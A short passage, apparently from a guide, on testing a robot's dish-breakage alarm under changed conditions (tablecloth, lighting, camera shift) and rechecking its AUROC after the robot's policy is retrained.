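| New tablecloth | 0 of 59 | 19% |
| Evening light | 0 of 59 | 35% |
| Camera moved by 3 cm | 5 of 59 | 24% |

The alarm passes the test with the tablecloth. In evening light, it is safe but interrupts too many good runs, so the operator installs a lamp. With a moved camera, it misses too many breakages, so the robot may start only after it has checked the camera's position against a fixed marker.

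9. Recheck after every update. Some months later, the developers retrain the policy with new demonstrations, and breakages fall from 14% to 5% of runs. It now takes about 1,180 runs to collect 59 of them. In those runs, the within-task AUROC is 0.90, with an interval of 0.85 to 0.95, so the alarm no longer passes the fourth check. The new policy breaks fewer dishes, but the tested alarm doesn't work well enough with it. The old policy stays in service until the developers have improved the score and repeated the checks from the fourth one on.
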